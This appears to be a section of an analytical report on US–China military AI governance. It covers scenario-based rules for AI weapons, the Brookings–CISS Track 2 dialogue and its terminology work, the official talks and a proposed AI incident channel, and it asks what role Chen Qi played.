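Zhu and colleagues conclude that no single route will dominate in the short term. Campaigners put moral pressure on governments, which find ways to reduce it. For example, a state can argue that better technology will make autonomous weapons comply with the law more reliably, or station them in the deep sea, far from people. The routes can also reinforce one another, since campaigners and arms-control experts both want to keep AI weapons from upsetting strategic stability.

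The Geneva talks fit this conclusion, but so would almost any outcome short of a widely accepted treaty. Zhu and colleagues do not explain when moral pressure outweighs power.

They also see the contest over who writes the rules as part of the rivalry between great powers, especially China and the United States. China has made several proposals. Zhu Rongsheng (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of militarised AI and a US–China response"), mentions a position paper on regulating military AI that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted to a CCW conference on 13 December 2021. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) covers AI much more broadly. In it, China urges all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI, but that passage doesn't specify any weapons or limits. China submitted the initiative again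 to a UN panel on science and technology in November 2025.

In 2025 China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts China's emphasis on development and access for poorer countries with an American approach that starts from security. Davutoğlu is more sceptical in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, and thinks both governments want rules that suit their own political models. (The essay misdates the 2023 initiative to July 2025.) Either way, an organisation for sharing AI and building poorer countries' capacity would do little to settle which weapons are acceptable.

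The wider UN debate on AI is divided too. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-sponsored resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, according to Mills (2026) in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. Xiao describes global governance as increasingly fragmented in *China's vision for global AI governance*, written after UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026.

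Chen does not appear to have commented publicly on China's AI proposals or on the UN's work on AI. His article on UN reform dates from November 2015, before he wrote about AI, so it does not show his view of either. The 2023 article ends by invoking a "community of shared future for mankind", a phrase that the Chinese government often uses and that also appears in the initiative. But the article was published seven months before the initiative, so its use of the phrase was not an endorsement of the initiative.

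### Rules for particular situations

Zhu and colleagues suggest avoiding the argument over definitions by starting from situations in which armies might use AI weapons and agreeing on what is allowed in each. Their example is an attack on troops stationed near a dam. The laws of war put dams off limits because their collapse could kill many civilians. An AI weapon might aim only at the troops and still bring down the dam, flooding the area downstream.

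The example involves two legal principles. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones, and *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A weapon could identify the soldiers correctly and still cause disproportionate harm to civilians, because a program trained to recognise soldiers and vehicles may take no account of the water behind the wall. Governments could agree, for example, that a person must assess the risk of flooding before any such strike, without first settling what "autonomous" means. Zhu and colleagues do not draft such a rule.

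Chen had already worked on a related problem. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi cite a 2022 article in *Computer Engineering and Applications* (计算机工程与应用) on the effectiveness and legal risks of using AI to recognise military targets. Its fourth author is 陈琪, almost certainly the same Chen Qi, since Zhu Rongsheng and Feng Ziwen are also co-authors. It is therefore a third journal article on AI by Chen, besides those of 2020 and 2023.

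The proposal fits a wider shift in arms control from limiting equipment to regulating behaviour. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, defended this shift at a summit on military AI in the Netherlands in February 2023. But Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi suggest that technologically strong states may want to secure their lead before they accept limits on equipment. Rules for particular situations would also have the drawback of letting a country keep every weapon it has.

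CISS has since tried the method with European experts. From 2024 to 2025 it held four dialogues with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organisation. In one scenario, a military AI system misidentifies civilian ships, and the countries involved have no standard way to contact each other. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge. The summary doesn't include participants' names, so it isn't evidence of Chen's own opinions.

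Zhu and colleagues leave open how anyone would verify compliance with such rules. A state could secretly attack an enemy's sensors, corrupt its data or label its own military sites as civilian so that AI weapons spare them. If an agreement banned these acts and a dam then collapsed after a strike, investigators could see the damage. But to assign blame, they would need to know whether the weapon had miscalculated the risk, an operator had ignored a warning or the enemy had tampered with the data. Much of the evidence would be in military computer records, which the attacker would have good reason to keep secret.

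## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and Chen Qi's part in it

The unofficial talks between CISS and Brookings grew out of a special session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2019. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, recounted this in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Fu and the retired general John Allen launched the project, and the first round took place in October 2019.

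Chris Meserole, who helped to set up the dialogue at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. The first was that breakthroughs such as AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had started talk of an arms race in both capitals, while the two governments hardly discussed the subject with each other. The second was his belief that norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between the two Cold War superpowers and spread from there. Su and Jia distrust nuclear analogies of this kind, although Meserole used his only to decide which countries should talk first.

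### How the talks work

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams meet in third countries, and they met online during the pandemic. They kept up two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst, as Xiao and Zhu (2024) recall in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*. By June 2026 they had held 14, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

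Membership has been fairly stable. Xiao Qian described a pool of nearly 30 experts on the Chinese side and more than 20 on the American side, not all of whom attend every round. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, was leading the American delegation by 2025.

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks this privacy helped, as did the dinners and side conversations at the early meetings, because the experts already knew one another when the pandemic forced them online. Each side also wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail, which Meserole considers among the most useful things they did. If each country believes the other is ignorant of the dangers and will rush ahead, both have a reason to cut corners on safety. A competent memo from the other side weakens that reason, at least for the people who read it.

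Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution introduced war games. She began with short hypothetical cases in which something went wrong by accident, and deliberately did not say whether the country involved was China or the United States. Later, Chinese and American experts played on the same team and worked through how an AI system's mistake in a conventional war might escalate. Other scenarios covered autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from these choices what each side feared most.

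### The problem of vocabulary

Early on, the participants realised they had no common definitions of basic terms, so neither team could be sure what the other meant. Xiao Qian said they took encouragement from the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion.

CISS and Brookings set up a working group on terminology. At the ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024, the teams discussed the first six entries, on weapons in general, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons, lethality, "autonomy and automation", and how people and machines work together. They compared the definitions that agencies of their own governments had published and did not try to negotiate a single definition of each term.

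Official definitions of an autonomous weapon differ widely. The Pentagon's covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to do more than people expected. A drone that picks its own targets but can be called back by its operator would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition but apparently not under the Chinese one. Two governments could therefore both promise to restrict "autonomous weapons" and mean almost entirely different machines.

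The term "human control" causes similar problems. In the Chinese edition of the June 2026 report from Tsinghua University, Qi Haotian of Peking University compares the Pentagon's standard of human judgement over the use of force with China's demand for human control at all times. Qi thinks the two positions are compatible in spirit, but they could diverge in practice. For example, an officer who sets a drone's search area in the morning has exercised judgement but may have no control over the drone by the afternoon.

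By April 2024 the working group had reached what Xiao and Zhu call consensus on 25 terms, though the two sides still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. A landmine, for example, acts without a human decision but is not intelligent, while a program that analyses satellite images may be highly capable but unable to fire anything. Xiao and Zhu suggest classifying weapons by their levels of both autonomy and intelligence.

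The teams published their first results in August 2024, and by June 2026 each side had released three terminology reports of its own, so "consensus" may be too strong a word. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the working group in September 2023, said its members wanted both to agree on definitions and to understand why theirs differed. This aim is more modest than a joint glossary, and more realistic for experts who cannot change their governments' definitions.

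One disagreement was about artificial general intelligence. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, observed in January 2025 that the Chinese participants were more doubtful about when, or whether, it would arrive. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese team, did not expect current methods to produce it, while Xiao Qian said scientists in China were divided. Schneider argued that leaders' beliefs matter more than the correct definition, since a leader who thinks a system has reached that level may be willing to let it make strategic decisions.

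### Papers and reports

Besides the glossaries and some interim reports, the dialogue has produced advice for governments. Shortly before the official talks of May 2024, a Brookings commentary suggested that they cover human oversight of military AI, cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, and AI-generated videos that interfere in politics. According to the same commentary, the two teams agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", though the "or" leaves the disagreement over human control unresolved.

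Members of both delegations later published *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which consists of an essay by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and signed replies by Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. It starts with a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI in a dangerous way (initiation). An AI-enabled system then does something (action), the action causes harm (effect), and the injured state reacts (response), perhaps with AI-enabled weapons of its own that can also fail.

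Sisson then asks which dangers governments should tackle first. Governments could rank the dangers by risk, meaning probability multiplied by seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system might cause a crisis, but this would leave out unforeseen ones. Or they could start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun prefers a mixture that gives priority to systems nearly ready for use while monitoring newer ones, in case an immature technology suddenly comes into service.

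Kahl is more concerned with verification. A drone with AI looks much like one without it from the outside. To tell them apart, inspectors would need so much access that either government could suspect them of spying. He therefore proposes steps that need little inspection, such as advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, ways to confirm that an official message is not an AI-generated fake, and a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and control.

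The replies also show political disagreement. Xiao describes US–China competition in AI as a security dilemma and focuses mainly on American export controls and investment restrictions. Zhu and colleagues similarly emphasised American suspicion in 2023. Kahl writes mainly about the technical and political difficulty of verification.

The CISS reports of 2026 show that the subject has widened. The March report from Tsinghua University followed separate meetings with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich that February, where misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals was on the agenda. In the June report, Sun argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic, and recommends examining each step of deployment and decision-making to find the dangers. Dong Ting notes that disinformation has hardly featured in US–China talks on AI, and proposes that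 the two governments give each other a few hours to check a suspicious video before reacting.

### What Chen Qi contributed

There is little evidence that Chen took part in any of this. His documented connection to the dialogue is his post as a deputy director of CISS, and none of the sources above places him at any of the 14 rounds. At the January 2025 webinar, Xiao Qian, Dong Ting and Lu Chuanying spoke for the Chinese side. Chen did not write any part of the joint piece on military AI or the two 2026 reports. Xiao, who has the same title at CISS, has represented the dialogue in public much more often.

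Chen may still have taken part. The early rounds were private, and the Chinese pool of nearly 30 experts is much larger than the group that appears at public events. His first report on AI with Zhu Rongsheng also dates from about the time the dialogue began. Zhu has co-written all of Chen's known articles on AI and, with Xiao, described the dialogue in 2024. The 2023 article's suggestion that governments agree on rules for particular situations resembles the dialogue's use of scenarios, but that similarity could have come through Zhu alone.

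The US–China Track 2 dialogue that Chen ran at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center was a separate project. That experience makes some role in the Brookings talks plausible, but it is not a reason to credit him with the glossaries or the teams' agreement on nuclear weapons.

### The official talks

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sun, they discussed the risks of the technology, its global governance and other issues of concern to each side. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the American attempt "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. The two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results.

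This weakens the case that the unofficial talks prepared the way for the official ones. By then the experts had been meeting for more than four years, and Brookings had published its suggestions only weeks earlier.

Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that no further official round followed for more than two years. The two countries' leaders agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, though, and after Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both governments promised to keep cooperating on AI. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume official talks.

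The talks restarted as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI in New York. China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, while export controls on chips were not on the agenda (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

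Less than a week later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue, hold the next round in November and open a channel for incidents. Xinhua reported the agreement in *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Trump administration already preferred this term, so the experts' long work on vocabulary probably did not influence the choice.

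ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same summit produced the understanding on human involvement in military operations. It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting.

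### Has the dialogue influenced governments?

Participants make a fairly modest case for Track 2. David Edelman, a former American official on the Brookings team, said in the podcast that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest", not trust. Experts can spend 100 hours on a problem that officials have no time for, and look for policies that might overlap. Governments can then adopt the ideas or deny any connection with them. Deniability makes frank discussion easier, but it also makes influence hard to prove, since officials don't have to say where they got an idea.

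According to Xiao and Zhu, the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. CISS also carries out research for China's foreign ministry and other ministries. Officials could therefore learn what the experts had discussed, but this does not show whether they acted on it.

The largest claim concerns nuclear weapons. Kahl said with pride that Biden and Xi had endorsed a principle on which the dialogue's participants already agreed, and Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, traced the leaders' agreement to the glossary. The timing fits, since Brookings had published the principle months before the leaders met in Lima. But American officials had made similar promises in 2019 and 2022, so the US government did not need the dialogue to come up with the idea. The experts might have helped make the principle acceptable in Beijing, but neither Kahl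 nor Forrest offered evidence that they did. Qi Haotian also writes that unofficial dialogues have had real effects on policy, but gives no example.

The incident channel is a similar case. Kahl had suggested standard procedures for communicating when military AI causes unintended effects, and on 3 September 2026 Xiao proposed emergency contact points between government agencies. Bessent made his proposal 17 days later. The resemblance may point to influence, but officials could easily have started from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

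Several participants have been frank about the dialogue's limits. Xiao Qian said in 2025 that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and that new sanctions made it harder to talk. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while the American team was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents, which experts cannot replace by comparing definitions. Xiao has since written about an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand advanced AI best but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis.

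At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, argued that official talks matter even if they achieve little at first, because they show that Beijing's leaders want the discussion (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Unofficial meetings cannot give that signal. The clearest achievement of the Brookings–CISS dialogue is that it has kept a group of Chinese and American specialists talking for seven years and given them a better idea of where they disagree.

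Their work would be useful in the incident channel. Chen Qi recommends that the channel at first only establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real and how far it has spread, and leave blame for later. Each side would send the time of the incident, the sectors affected, its initial confidence about the cause, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
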